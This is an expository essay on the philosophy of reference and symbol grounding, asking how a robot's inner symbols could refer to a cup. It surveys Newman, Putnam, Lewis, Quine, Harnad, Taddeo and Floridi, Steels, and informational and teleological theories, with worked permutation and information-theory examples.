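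Newman showed that a real relation can easily match an arbitrary list of pairs, which answers the objection that "linked" isn't a real relation because it is only such a list. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ, and a list pairs a with each of the other three. The relation of having names from different alphabets holds for exactly those pairs, and although it is trivial, it is more than a list. Requiring the relation to be *important* doesn't solve the problem, because someone who knows only which things a relation holds between cannot judge its importance, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic ingredient of the world. He concluded that people must have direct knowledge of at least one relation among unperceived events, such as what it is for two events to be causally next to each other. Votsis reports that Russell wrote to Newman admitting that he had been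 wrong to say that only structure can be known.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985 and applied it to scientific theories. If a theory is consistent and all its implications about observations are true, then claiming that *some* unobserved things are arranged as it describes adds only a claim about how many things there are. The robot's perfect model is a theory of this kind. Its predictions about signals are informative because they could have been wrong, but the claim that something outside the robot has the same arrangement as its symbols adds very little information.

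Votsis denies that structural knowledge is trivial. We can know by arithmetic alone that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two piles of stones and gets 256 has still learned something about the stones. Votsis argues that, similarly, scientists can learn by experiment that a physical system has a certain structure, even though set theory guarantees that some relation or other has it. The comparison isn't quite fair to Newman, because the count could have been different, whereas no experiment could show that a large enough world lacks a relation with a given structure. Votsis makes a stronger point in saying that scientists make a claim about one particular system, the one they have been observing. That claim is informative, but it depends on a connection between the system and the observations that is something more than structure. In any case, Votsis considers it a myth that anyone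 can uniquely pick out physical relations.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, people know only that some relations or other satisfy their theory, so they know only how many things there are. On the second, their knowledge singles out a particular structure, so they also know how the relations among things are arranged, but not which things they are. For example, someone could know that four people form a ring of acquaintances rather than a line without knowing who any of them is. The second reading rescues much of Russell's view, but it doesn't explain how C could refer to cups. Something must determine which things C stands for, and structure doesn't do that on either reading.

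### Putnam's ideal theory

Hilary Putnam extended the problem to language and thought in general. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), he imagines a theory of the world that is as good as any theory could be by human standards. It meets every operational constraint, meaning it agrees with whatever people observe and with the results of whatever they do. If it says that a cow is in front of someone at a certain time, it will seem to that person that a cow is there. It also meets every theoretical constraint, such as consistency, simplicity and elegance. Putnam asks whether meeting all these constraints determines what the theory's words refer to.

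He argues that it doesn't. By a standard theorem of logic, any consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of objects and an assignment of them to the theory's words that makes all its sentences true. The objects might be numbers. If the world contains infinitely many things and the theory includes that claim, some model has exactly as many members as the world has things. One can then pair each member of the model with a thing in the world and copy the relations across, as in the example of the cup, the ball, the lamp and the spoon. The resulting assignment of things in the world to words makes the whole theory true, yet nothing in the procedure pairs the word "cow" with cows.

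Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, applies the argument to an agent that has only its sensations to go on. Even if the theory correctly predicts all of them, the words "cat" and "dog" still stand for different things under different assignments. He then turns to psychologists who describe the brain as a computer with an inner language, "mentalese". If the brain understands this language only by having a program for using it, and the program deals only with what is inside the computer, Putnam asks, "how do extensions ever come into the picture at all?" The extension of a predicate is the set of things it applies to. The same question applies equally to C.

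Putnam's theorems make the argument look more technical than it is. The philosopher David Lewis (1984) points out in *Putnam's Paradox* that the argument's central step is almost trivial, because it requires only that a copy of a model satisfy the same sentences as the original. He also says that Newman anticipated the argument.

### Rotating a cup, a ball and a lamp

The simplest version of the argument starts with an ordinary assignment of referents to symbols and shuffles it. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, illustrates this with two cats and a cherry. The same method works for the robot's table, which has a cup on the left, a ball in the middle and a lamp on the right. The lamp is too big for the robot's gripper. The robot has three names, N1, N2 and N3, and two predicates, G and L. An engineer would say that the names stand for the cup, the ball and the lamp, that G means "fits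 in the gripper", and that L means "is to the left of".

The second assignment is the first with the cup replaced throughout by the ball, the ball by the lamp and the lamp by the cup.

| Symbol | Engineer's assignment | Rotated assignment |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | cup | ball |
| N2 | ball | lamp |
| N3 | lamp | cup |
| G | cup, ball | ball, lamp |
| L | cup–ball, cup–lamp, ball–lamp | ball–lamp, ball–cup, lamp–cup |

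Under the engineer's assignment, G(N1) is true because N1 stands for the cup, which fits in the gripper. Under the rotated assignment, it is true because N1 stands for the ball, which is on the new list for G. G(N3) is false under both because the lamp is not on the first list for G and the cup is not on the second. L(N1, N2) is true under both because the first list for L contains cup–ball and the second contains ball–lamp.

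The two predicates and three names give twelve simple sentences, three with G and nine with L, and all twelve keep their truth values. If π is the rotation, so that π(cup) is the ball, then a name that originally stood for x now stands for π(x), and G now applies to π(x) exactly when it originally applied to x. Likewise, L now holds between π(x) and π(y) exactly when it originally held between x and y. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. Sentences about everything or something on the table keep theirs too, because the rotation only rearranges the same three objects.

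Three objects allow six arrangements, counting the original, and ten allow 3,628,800. The same sentences are true under every arrangement. So even with a complete and accurate list of the robot's sentences, no one can work out from the list whether N1 stands for the cup, the ball or the lamp.

Nothing on the table moves in this example, but a real robot's symbols have to work when things move. If someone puts the lamp at the left-hand end, L(N3, N1) becomes true on the engineer's assignment. It also becomes true on the rotated one, as long as L means "is what the rotation puts in place of something further left". Each sentence is then true in the same arrangements of the table under both assignments. In his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam extended the method to all possible circumstances by letting the reinterpretation depend on the facts.

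Rotated assignments are harder to defend when objects can cease to exist. If someone smashes the lamp, N3 should be left without a referent, but on the rotated assignment it stands for the cup, which is still there. Button discusses a proposal by Vann McGee that a name must stand for the same object in every situation where that object exists, and for nothing in the others. This excludes many rotations, but not those among objects that exist in all the same situations, and it doesn't explain what connected N3 to the lamp in the first place.

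### Why a sentence about causes does not help

The obvious objection is that the cup, not the ball, produces certain signals in the robot. Suppose light from the cup causes signal 7. One could add "N1 causes signal 7" to the robot's theory and keep the signals fixed when the objects rotate, since the signals are what the robot observes.

The sentence stays true under the rotation, like any other. N1 now stands for the ball, and "causes", which used to apply to the cup and signal 7, now applies to the ball and signal 7. The ball doesn't cause signal 7, but "causes" no longer stands for causing. It stands for a relation that the ball has to signal 7 because the rotation put the ball in the place of the cup, which does cause the signal. If someone adds that "causes" means *real* causing, "real" can be reinterpreted in the same way. Putnam remarked in 1977 that how "causes" refers to one relation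 is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" refers to cats.

Putnam used the same reply against causal theories of reference. He says that proposing such a theory is "just adding more theory". Its sentences join all the others, and countless assignments of referents to words make the enlarged theory true. The causal theory would fix reference only if the word "causes" were already attached to one definite relation "with metaphysical glue".

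### Meeting a constraint and believing in it

Lewis answers that Putnam has misunderstood how a constraint works. A causal constraint requires a symbol's referent to actually be the cause, rather than requiring some sentence about causes to come out true. The rotated assignment fails that test because it pairs N1 with the ball, and the ball doesn't cause signal 7. It fails whatever claims about causes the robot's theory contains, and even if the theory contains none.

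Lewis knew that this answer would not win the argument with Putnam. Whenever the defender of a constraint describes it, the critic can ask what gives those words their reference. Repeating the same account looks circular, and the critic can ask the same question about any new one. Lewis compares this to arguing with a sceptic who may challenge every premise. The defender can't win under those rules, but the account may still be correct, and its words may refer in the way it describes.

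Lewis thinks Putnam's reply looks convincing because of a deeper assumption, that people fix what their words refer to by deciding on it. "We interpret our languages or nothing does," Putnam wrote. On this view, any constraint on reference holds only because people have adopted it, and adopting it means adding something to what they say or think. Lewis takes the paradox to show that this view is wrong, and that what people say and think doesn't even settle *how* their words get their referents, which is a form of externalism. Externalism is easy to accept for the robot, since nobody supposes that it made C refer to cups by deciding that it should.

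Lewis is right that meeting a constraint differs from believing in it. It is harder to explain why reference should depend on causation rather than on the gerrymandered relation that the ball bears to signal 7, since every rotated assignment meets a correspondingly rotated constraint. A defender of causation can reply that removing the cup would stop signal 7, while removing the ball would not. Putnam anticipated this reply and argued that claims about what *would* happen can also be reinterpreted. Lewis could repeat that what matters is the effect of removing the cup, whatever the words for it mean, but the disagreement would remain unresolved.

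Lampronti (2024), in *Why the Causal Theory of Reference Fails to Immunize Metaphysical Realism*, is among the later writers who side with Putnam, and poses a dilemma for the causal theory. If it is an ordinary empirical theory, then it is more theory, and countless assignments of its words to things satisfy it. If it is something else, then it credits causation with a magical power to attach words to things. The first half seems weak, because the theory that the moon causes the tides is also empirical, and the moon moves the sea regardless of how anyone interprets that theory.

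Button defends Putnam in a more limited way. He argues against realists who think that even a theory that is ideal by every human standard might be completely false, perhaps because everyone is a brain in a vat. In his view, anyone who takes that possibility seriously must also take seriously the possibility that their words have no definite reference, and this second doubt is incoherent because stating it requires meaningful words. He suspects that philosophers use terms such as "causal" and "natural" as incantations, which seem to solve a problem just by naming its solution. But he doesn't think Putnam's alternative succeeds, and he ends up somewhere between Putnam and the realists.

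Putnam never concluded that words fail to refer. He thought the trouble came from describing the whole use of a language and then asking what its interpretation was, as though use left that open. On his alternative, to understand a sentence is to know how to verify it, and it is trivial that "cat" refers to cats. Bas van Fraassen, in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, likewise accepts the argument but holds that the paradox dissolves once one considers the people who use the language and what they do with it. This helps with the engineer's own words, because she can't seriously wonder whether "cup" refers to cups while she is using the word to ask the question. It helps less with C, because she asks about C in her own language, not the robot's, and the answer isn't trivial.

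The same difference limits what Putnam's argument can show about the robot. He objects to using causes to explain how *all* language refers, including the word "causes". The engineer isn't trying to do that, so she can take for granted what her own words refer to, look at the table, and find out that the cup causes signal 7 and the ball doesn't. Putnam allows for this kind of inquiry when he says that a causal account of how devices in the nervous system turn information from the environment into mentalese could be worthwhile as science or as philosophy. His argument therefore shows that the pattern of the robot's symbols doesn't determine what they refer to, but it doesn't rule out that the pattern and the robot's causal links together could.

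### Divisions in nature

Lewis thought that causal theories of reference work often but not always, and he preferred to treat causal facts as part of the description that speakers associate with a word. He admitted that such a description really is more theory, so he needed a different kind of constraint. He took one from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists but was not a realist himself.

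The proposal is that some things and classes are better suited than others to be referred to, whatever anyone thinks about them. Things can be grouped into classes in countless ways, and most of these classes are a jumble, but a few follow real similarities and differences, or "joints", in nature. Lewis calls these classes eligible, some more so than others. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of "grue" things is far less eligible than any of these. "Grue" is Nelson Goodman's word for whatever is green if someone examines it before a certain date and blue otherwise. Single objects also vary in eligibility. Lewis's example of a poor candidate is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

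Lewis thinks the most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. The longer the chain of definitions connecting another property to these, the less eligible it is. The chain for cats is long, but the chain for a random jumble of things is far longer. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making its speakers' beliefs come out true and giving their words eligible referents. He accepts that this leaves moderate vagueness about what words refer to.

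In the example of the cup, the ball and the lamp, eligibility counts against the rotated assignment only because of its predicates. The ball is as eligible as the cup, so switching N1 from the cup to the ball does not in itself make the assignment worse. The rotated L is much less eligible than "is to the left of", because no one could define it without first defining the real relation and then adding the rotation. Eligibility therefore constrains what the names refer to only indirectly, by ruling out the strange predicates that a rotation usually requires.

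Some rotations don't require strange predicates. In the ring of four acquaintances, replacing Ann with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with Dan and Dan with Ann leaves the list of acquaintances unchanged, so "knows" keeps its ordinary meaning while every name refers to a different person. Both assignments are equally eligible. A robot between two identical cups in a perfectly symmetrical room would present the same difficulty. Neither the pattern of its symbols nor the world's natural divisions would determine which cup a name stood for, but its causal links with one of the cups could.

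Button has more general doubts. Lewis supposes that there are just enough elite properties to describe the world completely. But two sets with no properties in common might each be just enough, and then nothing would guarantee a single best interpretation. It is also unclear what makes one property more elite than another, or how anyone could find out. By Lewis's own account, Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to be discovering such properties, so anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in them.

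In 2018 Shamik Dasgupta raised a related challenge about imaginary people who build their theories from gerrymandered properties, which stand to Lewis's elite ones as grue stands to green. These people have their own word for the merit of such theories, and by that standard their theories are better than ours. Dasgupta asks what makes our standard objectively superior to theirs. The same question arises for reference, because these people could define a relation like reference that favours gerrymandered things. A follower of Lewis can fairly answer that facts about real similarity are no less objective because another standard exists. But this doesn't yet explain why reference should depend on those facts.

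### Gavagai

W. V. Quine had reached a similar difficulty by a different argument in 1960. He imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are the attached parts of a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and a portion of the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. "Gavagai" could refer to any of these. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts and its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which of the speaker's words means "the same". Translating that word differently, for example as "belongs with", would make the speaker's answers fit rabbit parts instead.

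An engineer examining the robot is in the linguist's position, except that she can also look inside the robot. She still has to work out whether a symbol refers to the cup or only to its near side, just as the linguist has to work out whether a word refers to the rabbit or to its parts.

Quine's alternatives are harder to exclude than Putnam's. A causal constraint rules out the rotated assignment, because it pairs N1 with a ball that has no part in producing signal 7. But the same constraint doesn't rule out the near side of the cup, which reflects the light that activates C. Eligibility doesn't clearly favour the whole cup either, since Lewis concedes in a footnote that rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. To show that C refers to the cup and not to its near side, a theory of reference would need a criterion for choosing among the things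 that help to activate C.

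## Harnad's proposal to ground symbols in learned sensory categories

The relations among the robot's symbols don't determine what those symbols refer to. Harnad reached a similar conclusion in 1990 by imagining someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters using other unfamiliar ones, so looking up a word only leads to more words to look up. Harnad thinks this would be very hard but perhaps possible, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on a language they already know and on their experience of the world.

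He then supposes that the learner has no first language and must learn Chinese from the dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, even with all of Chinese literature to study (a claim that now bears on language models). In his view, a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the program's symbols could get their meaning from something other than more meaningless symbols.

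Fodor's answer was that the symbols have to be connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad objects that this makes the connection sound as simple as plugging in a camera. He thinks that picking out horses or cups from the patterns they produce on a sensor is most of what a theory of cognition has to explain.

### From sensory copies to symbols

Harnad proposes a different kind of inner representation for each of two human abilities. The first is discrimination, such as telling two horses apart or judging how alike they are. The second is identification, such as calling an animal a horse and not a mule.

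For discrimination, Harnad proposes iconic representations, which are analogue copies that preserve the shape of the patterns objects produce on the sense organs. The system compares two inputs by laying one icon over the other and measuring the mismatch. The robot could do this by subtracting one camera list from another, squaring the differences and adding them up. The total would be the same if the camera sent its pixels in another order or reversed its brightness scale. But if the camera blended all the numbers together, only identical scenes would be certain to keep the same total, zero. The robot would then have to learn which lists count as similar, so icons depend on a fairly orderly encoding.

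Harnad does not claim that icons refer to anything. He says an icon of a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. Icons are also no use for identifying things, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another.

Identification requires categorical representations. The system forms these by filtering its icons to keep only the invariant features, which reliably separate members of a category from the things it might confuse with them. Some of the detectors for these features may be innate, but Harnad thinks that people learn most of them. He suggests that a neural network could do the learning. It would receive icons, produce names, get feedback on whether the names were right, and adjust its connections until it stopped making mistakes. The features it learns depend on which alternatives it has to tell apart. If the robot's table only ever held cups and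 balls, a handle would be enough to identify a cup, but once someone added a jug, which also has a handle, the network would need a different feature.

The name that a detector produces is an elementary symbol, and the system can combine such symbols into new ones. In Harnad's example, a system has learned to detect horses and stripes, and it is then given the description

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

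A system with detectors for horses and stripes can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one if it has been given the definition "striped horse". The Chinese dictionary defines a zebra the same way, but the words in its definition aren't connected to detectors. Harnad claims only that some symbols need a direct sensory connection and that the rest can inherit their grounding from these, with the help of logical words such as "not" and "all". "Horse" need not be one of the directly connected symbols.

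Taddeo and Floridi's 2005 review, *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, describes a small network that Harnad and two colleagues built to demonstrate this inheritance. It had 49 input units that served as a crude retina and six for names. It learned to sort pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then to name them. Finally it learned new words from combinations of names, such as "square is symmetric". Harnad and his colleagues call learning from the pictures "sensorimotor toil" and learning from the descriptions "symbolic theft", because descriptions give the network a category without the work of learning it from pictures.

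A learned detector that activates N1 for the cup but not for the ball also provides the kind of causal link that rules out the rotated assignment.

### The robotic Turing test

Harnad also wanted a test of whether a system's symbols mean what people take them to mean. Alan Turing's test, which Harnad labels T2, uses only text exchanges. Harnad's T3, or Total Turing Test, requires a robot that can do everything people can do with words and with things. It would have to tell cups apart, handle them, name them, describe them and act on other people's descriptions of them. Harnad thinks success would fix the interpretation of the robot's symbols. For example, an engineer who read the symbol C as "ball" would soon notice that the robot brought cups when asked for C.

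A symbol system alone could not pass T3, because it has no eyes or hands, and turning light into signals is a physical process that a program can only simulate. Harnad uses this point against Searle. The man in the robot's head can manipulate all the symbols, but he can't do the camera's work by following rules. He is therefore only part of the system, so his failure to understand the symbols doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand them.

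This argument proves less than it seems to, because the camera immediately turns light into numbers, and everything after that, including the neural network, could be a program. Harnad concedes in a footnote that if simulated networks can do whatever real ones can, they are just another family of symbolic algorithms. So a robot that passed T3 might still be a program with a camera and an arm, which is the kind of machine Searle had in mind.

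Harnad admits that even a robot that passed the test might lack "subjective meaning", the feeling of understanding what one says, though he thinks nobody can hope for a better test. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, the philosopher Vincent Müller distinguishes an "easy" problem from a "hard" one, as David Chalmers did for consciousness. The easy problem is to reproduce what meaning does in behaviour, and the hard one is to explain the experience of understanding. Müller recommends working on the easy problem.

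### A ban on borrowed meanings

Harnad wanted the meanings to be the system's own, and Taddeo and Floridi turn this into a strict requirement. They call it the zero semantical commitment condition, or Z condition:

- Nobody may build meanings into the agent in advance.
- Nobody who already has meanings may supply them from outside.
- The agent may have other resources, such as sensors, motors, memory and learning algorithms, as long as these are not already semantic.

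They apply the condition to Harnad's proposal and seven others, by Michael Mayo, Ron Sun, Paul Davidsson, Paul Vogt, Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen, Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn, and Paulina Varshavskaya.

| Proposal | Where the symbols are supposed to get their meaning | Objection in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Networks learn to detect categories | A trainer picks the examples, or a designer builds in biases |
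| Mayo | The agent forms categories that help with its tasks | The agent needs a grasp of functions that it did not develop itself |
| Sun | The agent learns by trial and error, then extracts rules | The programmer sets the goals and rewards |
| Davidsson | Machine learning builds concepts for recognising things | People select the descriptions or classify the examples |
| Vogt | Two robots agree on names for what they see | The naming game assumes that their symbols are already grounded |
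| Rosenstein and Cohen | A robot groups its actions by plotting distance against time | The designer supplies the coordinate system |
| Billard and Dautenhahn | Eight learners imitate a teacher agent | The teacher knows the whole vocabulary from the start |
| Varshavskaya | A robot head, Kismet, learns words as a way to satisfy its drives | A human trainer links each word to its object |

Taddeo and Floridi conclude that all eight fail. They ask how a robot could ground its symbols by itself, and they don't deny that engineers could build a robot with grounded symbols.

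Taddeo and Floridi's verdict is convincing for the learners that copied a teacher's vocabulary, but much less so for Rosenstein and Cohen's robot. Plotting distance against time looks like ordinary processing, which the condition permits, and their review gives no test for distinguishing a semantic resource from a permitted one. Their case against Harnad has a similar weakness. Some networks find clusters in their data without a trainer. Taddeo and Floridi object that someone outside must still check whether the clusters make sense, but the network forms the same clusters whether or not anyone does.

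### Meanings from the robot's own actions

Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposed a design of their own. Their robot consists of two linked machines. The first moves around a laboratory, and each kind of action puts it into a particular internal state. The second reads these states, but more coarsely, so it may register a left turn and a right turn as the same. When a state is new, the second machine takes an unused symbol from its stock, pairs it with the state and stores the pair. When the state recurs, it produces the same symbol again. If e is an interaction with the environment, f gives the resulting state of the first machine and g gives the symbol for that state, then

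symbol = g(f(e))

On this account, a symbol means the internal state it is paired with and, through that state, the robot's action. Taddeo and Floridi argue that this satisfies the Z condition, because the states arise whenever the robot moves and the pairing is purely mechanical. The robot must also come to reuse its symbols consistently, which they suggest could evolve. In their scenario, agents compete for energy in local niches, and in some niches agents do better if their most-used pairings grow stronger.

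This also fails by the standard of their own review. They rejected Sun's appeal to artificial evolution because a programmer chooses the environment and decides what counts as fitness. In their scenario, somebody also has to set the energy levels so that the right learning rule succeeds. They also objected to built-in biases in networks, and the second machine's coarse grouping of states is one.

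Müller presents them with a dilemma. If the robot succeeds at something, it has goals, and they had counted built-in or imposed goals as a breach of the condition in other systems. If it has no goals, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, their own example of behaviour that needs no semantic resources.

The proposal's symbols also stand only for the robot's own states and actions, so C could mean something like "gripping" but not "cup". Taddeo and Floridi add that an action supplies the meaning even when the robot performs it incorrectly, so the symbols could hardly misrepresent anything.

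### Robots that invent their own words

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) accepts much of the complaint about designers. In the early 1970s, the robot Shakey could obey a command to go to the next room and approach a big pyramid, but its programmers had worked out in advance how "big" and "pyramid" applied to what it sensed. Later robots learned such concepts from examples, but people still chose the examples and took the words from a human language. Steels and his team therefore set out to build robots that would invent both their categories and their words.

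In their colour guessing game, two humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall walk up to a table with colour samples on it. One is the speaker and the other the hearer, and at the start neither has any colour categories or words. A round goes like this:

1. The speaker picks a sample and looks for a category that fits it and none of the others. A category is a region around a prototype colour. If no category works, the speaker adds a new prototype.
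2. The speaker utters its word for the category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
3. The hearer looks up the category it links with that word and points to the sample that fits.
4. If this is the sample the speaker picked, both robots strengthen the link between word and category and weaken its rivals. If not, they weaken the link, and the hearer uses the feedback to guess what an unfamiliar word means.

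The results come from a population of 20 agents. The team often ran several agents on the same robot body, loading each before its turn. Agents used a word more after it worked, which made it work more often, until the whole population shared a vocabulary. Their colour categories also became more alike. Agents that practised telling colours apart without talking did well at it, but their categories varied much more from agent to agent. Steels reports "almost total success" at the guessing game. Without shared words and categories, the agents would have pointed to the right sample only by chance.

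Steels and Belpaeme report the full study in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, calls its experiments simulations, so physical robots may have played only some of the games. He thinks the experiments have the right components but put them together wrongly. He says that colours are not typical categories and that language is more than naming. Its great advantage is that people can learn new categories by being told about them, as in the zebra example. Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, likewise thinks the most research is needed on the step from symbols that point to things to symbols related to one another, a step the colour words don't take.

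### Where the goals come from

Steels can fairly say that nobody gave his robots their colour categories or their words. The experimenters influenced the categories by choosing the samples, and a table of blue samples led the robots to make fine distinctions among blues, but people's surroundings influence their categories too. However, the experimenters did supply the purpose of the game, because they wrote the script and decided what counted as success. Müller asks, "'Success' to whom?", and the robots indeed had no use for the samples they pointed at.

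The natural reply is that people didn't choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave infants hunger, curiosity and an interest in other people, and adults then teach them words. If the Z condition applied to people, their words would fail it too. Taddeo and Floridi answer that we may assume an innate disposition for language and a community of speakers in people, but not in machines. That is reasonable if the question is how meaning could arise where there was none, but less so if the question is whether C refers to cups, because a child who learns "cup" from her parents still refers to cups when she uses it.

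Evolved goals may still differ from installed ones, since an organism's survival depends on its evolved goals. In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, van Hateren (2015) argues that a causal link between a symbol and an object isn't enough to make the symbol about the object. In his theory, each organism has an implicit estimate of its own fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction. When the estimate is low, the organism varies its behaviour more, which gives it a chance of finding something better. Lineages with poor estimates tend to die out, so the estimate comes to be about the organism's real fitness. Its components, such as a state that signals danger, are then about the things that affect fitness. Copying this in a robot would involve potentially unlimited self-reproduction, which van Hateren thinks people would probably not accept. He leaves open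 whether any other goal would work.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that a purely computational system can't have the goals that grounding needs. Its symbols may have meaning from the start, but then computation didn't produce that meaning. Otherwise, the system starts without desires or intentions, because these are always about something. Yet Müller thinks that a symbol can come to refer to gold only if someone intends it to. Uses of the word "gold" have many causes, including jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks, and only an intention singles out the metal. The system is worse off than Searle in his room, who wants to learn Chinese and knows that it is a language. Müller concludes that if the mind is just a computer, some meanings must be innate, and he suspects that desire is what computers lack.

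The weak point is the claim that intention has to come first, because an intention to refer to gold is already about gold and so needs explaining as much as the symbol does. Müller also says in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no semantics. If that is right, designers could give a robot such goals without giving it meanings, but they would still have to explain how the goals connect a symbol with gold rather than with jewellers' shops.

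### Cups and cup-like signals

Harnad's account also leaves the content question open, even for a robot with goals of its own. The detector works on signals from the camera, so whenever a trainer rewards the network for responding to a cup, she also rewards it for responding to certain lists of numbers. Training can separate cups from bowls when they produce different signals, but it can't separate cups from the signals by which the robot detects them, so it can't determine which of the two C refers to. The psychologist Mark Bickhard raises the related objection that a detector gives the robot no information about what set it off.

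Harnad comes close to this difficulty in a footnote about gold, an example he takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might start by calling any shiny yellow metal "gold", then find that some of it is fool's gold and that they need better features to tell the two apart. Harnad says "gold" would still have been the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. But if their detector had fixed the word's reference, "gold" would have referred to everything shiny and yellow, and they would have had no mistake to discover. Harnad can call it a mistake only because he assumes they were already trying to pick out gold, and his account of detectors doesn't explain what made gold their target.

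## Reference through causes, information and biological function

Externalists hold that gold or a cup is the target of a detector because of how the detector's symbol is connected to things outside the agent. Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper did much to start the modern interest in causal theories. He considered a photograph of one of two identical twins, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls Judy and Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, but it is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

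On this view, C can refer to cups even though the robot has access only to its signals. The right connection between cups and C is enough, whether or not anyone knows about it. Defenders of the view are therefore not persuaded by Putnam's complaint that a theory of the connection is just more theory. They disagree about which connection is right.

The crudest causal theory says that C refers to whatever causes it. Nobody defends this version, because if a bowl activated C, C would refer to the bowl too, and the agent could never mistake a bowl for a cup. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The theory also doesn't explain why C refers to the cup and not to the light, the image on the camera chip or the list of numbers through which the cup activates C. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

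### More information about the image than about the cup

Dretske's first theory, from 1981, defined representation's basis, information, in terms of probability. A state C carries the information that a cup is present only if the probability of a cup, given C and certain background conditions, is exactly 1. Real signals are rarely that reliable, and a state that guarantees a cup can't be mistaken about one. Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* examines newer theories that drop the demand for certainty and instead appeal to whatever an inner state correlates with *most* strongly. This favours the image over the cup, as a small calculation shows.

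Suppose a cup stands in front of the camera half the time. The image shows a cup 90% of the time when one is there and 10% of the time when one isn't. C is active exactly when the image shows a cup.

Information theory measures how much C reduces someone's uncertainty about something else. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

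An even chance gives H(0.5) = 1 bit. The cup is there half the time and the image shows one half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each. Learning C removes all the uncertainty about the image. It leaves a 10% chance of being wrong about the cup, and H(0.1) is about 0.47 bits. Therefore:

- information in C about the image = 1 − 0 = 1 bit
- information in C about the cup = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

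No choice of numbers could put the cup ahead. Write I(C; X) for the information C carries about X, and I(C; X | Y) for what it adds about X for someone who already knows Y. One can divide the information C carries about the cup and the image together in two ways:

I(C; cup, image) = I(C; image) + I(C; cup | image)

I(C; cup, image) = I(C; cup) + I(C; image | cup)

The cup affects C only through the image, so someone who already knows the image learns nothing more about the cup from C. The last term of the first line is therefore zero. The last term of the second line can't be negative, so I(C; image) is at least as large as I(C; cup), a result called the data-processing inequality. In the example, the second line is 1 = 0.53 + 0.47. Better software can't make I(C; cup) the larger of the two, because the software has only the camera's output to work on, and even with a perfect camera they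 would only be equal.

The same difficulty arises for brains. The brain's fusiform face area responds to faces, but Artiga and Sebastián point out that its activity will normally correlate even more strongly with activity at earlier stages of vision. If a brain region represents whatever its activity correlates with most strongly, then the fusiform face area represents other neurons rather than faces.

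Such theories can also pick the wrong distal object. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose that either insect has a 60% chance of activating a predator's warning state, and that droneflies make up 60% of the two populations combined. Most of the warnings are then false alarms, and a purely statistical theory could imply that the state represents droneflies. But the predator keeps away because bees are dangerous, and its behavior would make no sense if the state represented droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián object that, on such a theory, killing some bees could change what the state represents. They suggest that a theory of reference also needs the notion of function.

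### Dretske's several routes to one object

In 1986 Dretske had revised his theory so that C represents whatever it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, because a thing can fail to perform its function, as a diseased heart does. C can acquire its function through learning. Suppose the robot's reaching succeeds when C is active near cups, and this success strengthens C's control over the arm. That gives C the function of indicating cups, so it malfunctions when a bowl activates it.

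Fodor had objected to an earlier appeal to learning. He argued that a bowl shown on the last day of training would also have activated C, so the robot might equally have learned to detect cups-or-bowls. If C means "cup" only because the trainer wanted a cup detector, then its content is borrowed from the trainer. A robot that learns from the physical results of its actions avoids this problem, because reaching for a handle fails when the object is a bowl, whatever the trainer wants.

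Dretske recognised that function alone doesn't solve the distality problem. Some bacteria need to avoid oxygen, and contain magnets that steer them along the earth's magnetic field down into sediment with little of it. A bar magnet can draw them upwards, where the oxygen kills them. The magnets' signal is then wrong if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but correct if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection doesn't settle which function they have, because it favoured bacteria that reached the sediment by following the field.

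Dretske thought that an agent with only one way of detecting something could never settle this, but that an agent with several could. Suppose an engineer adds a touch sensor and a microphone to the robot's camera. Each sensor correctly registers whether a cup is present 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and C is active when at least two of them register a cup. C then matches the presence or absence of the cup 97.2% of the time, but matches any one sensor only 91% of the time. It carries about 0.82 bits about the cup and about 0.56 bits about each sensor. So C can carry more information about the cup than about any individual signal, which it couldn't do with the camera alone.

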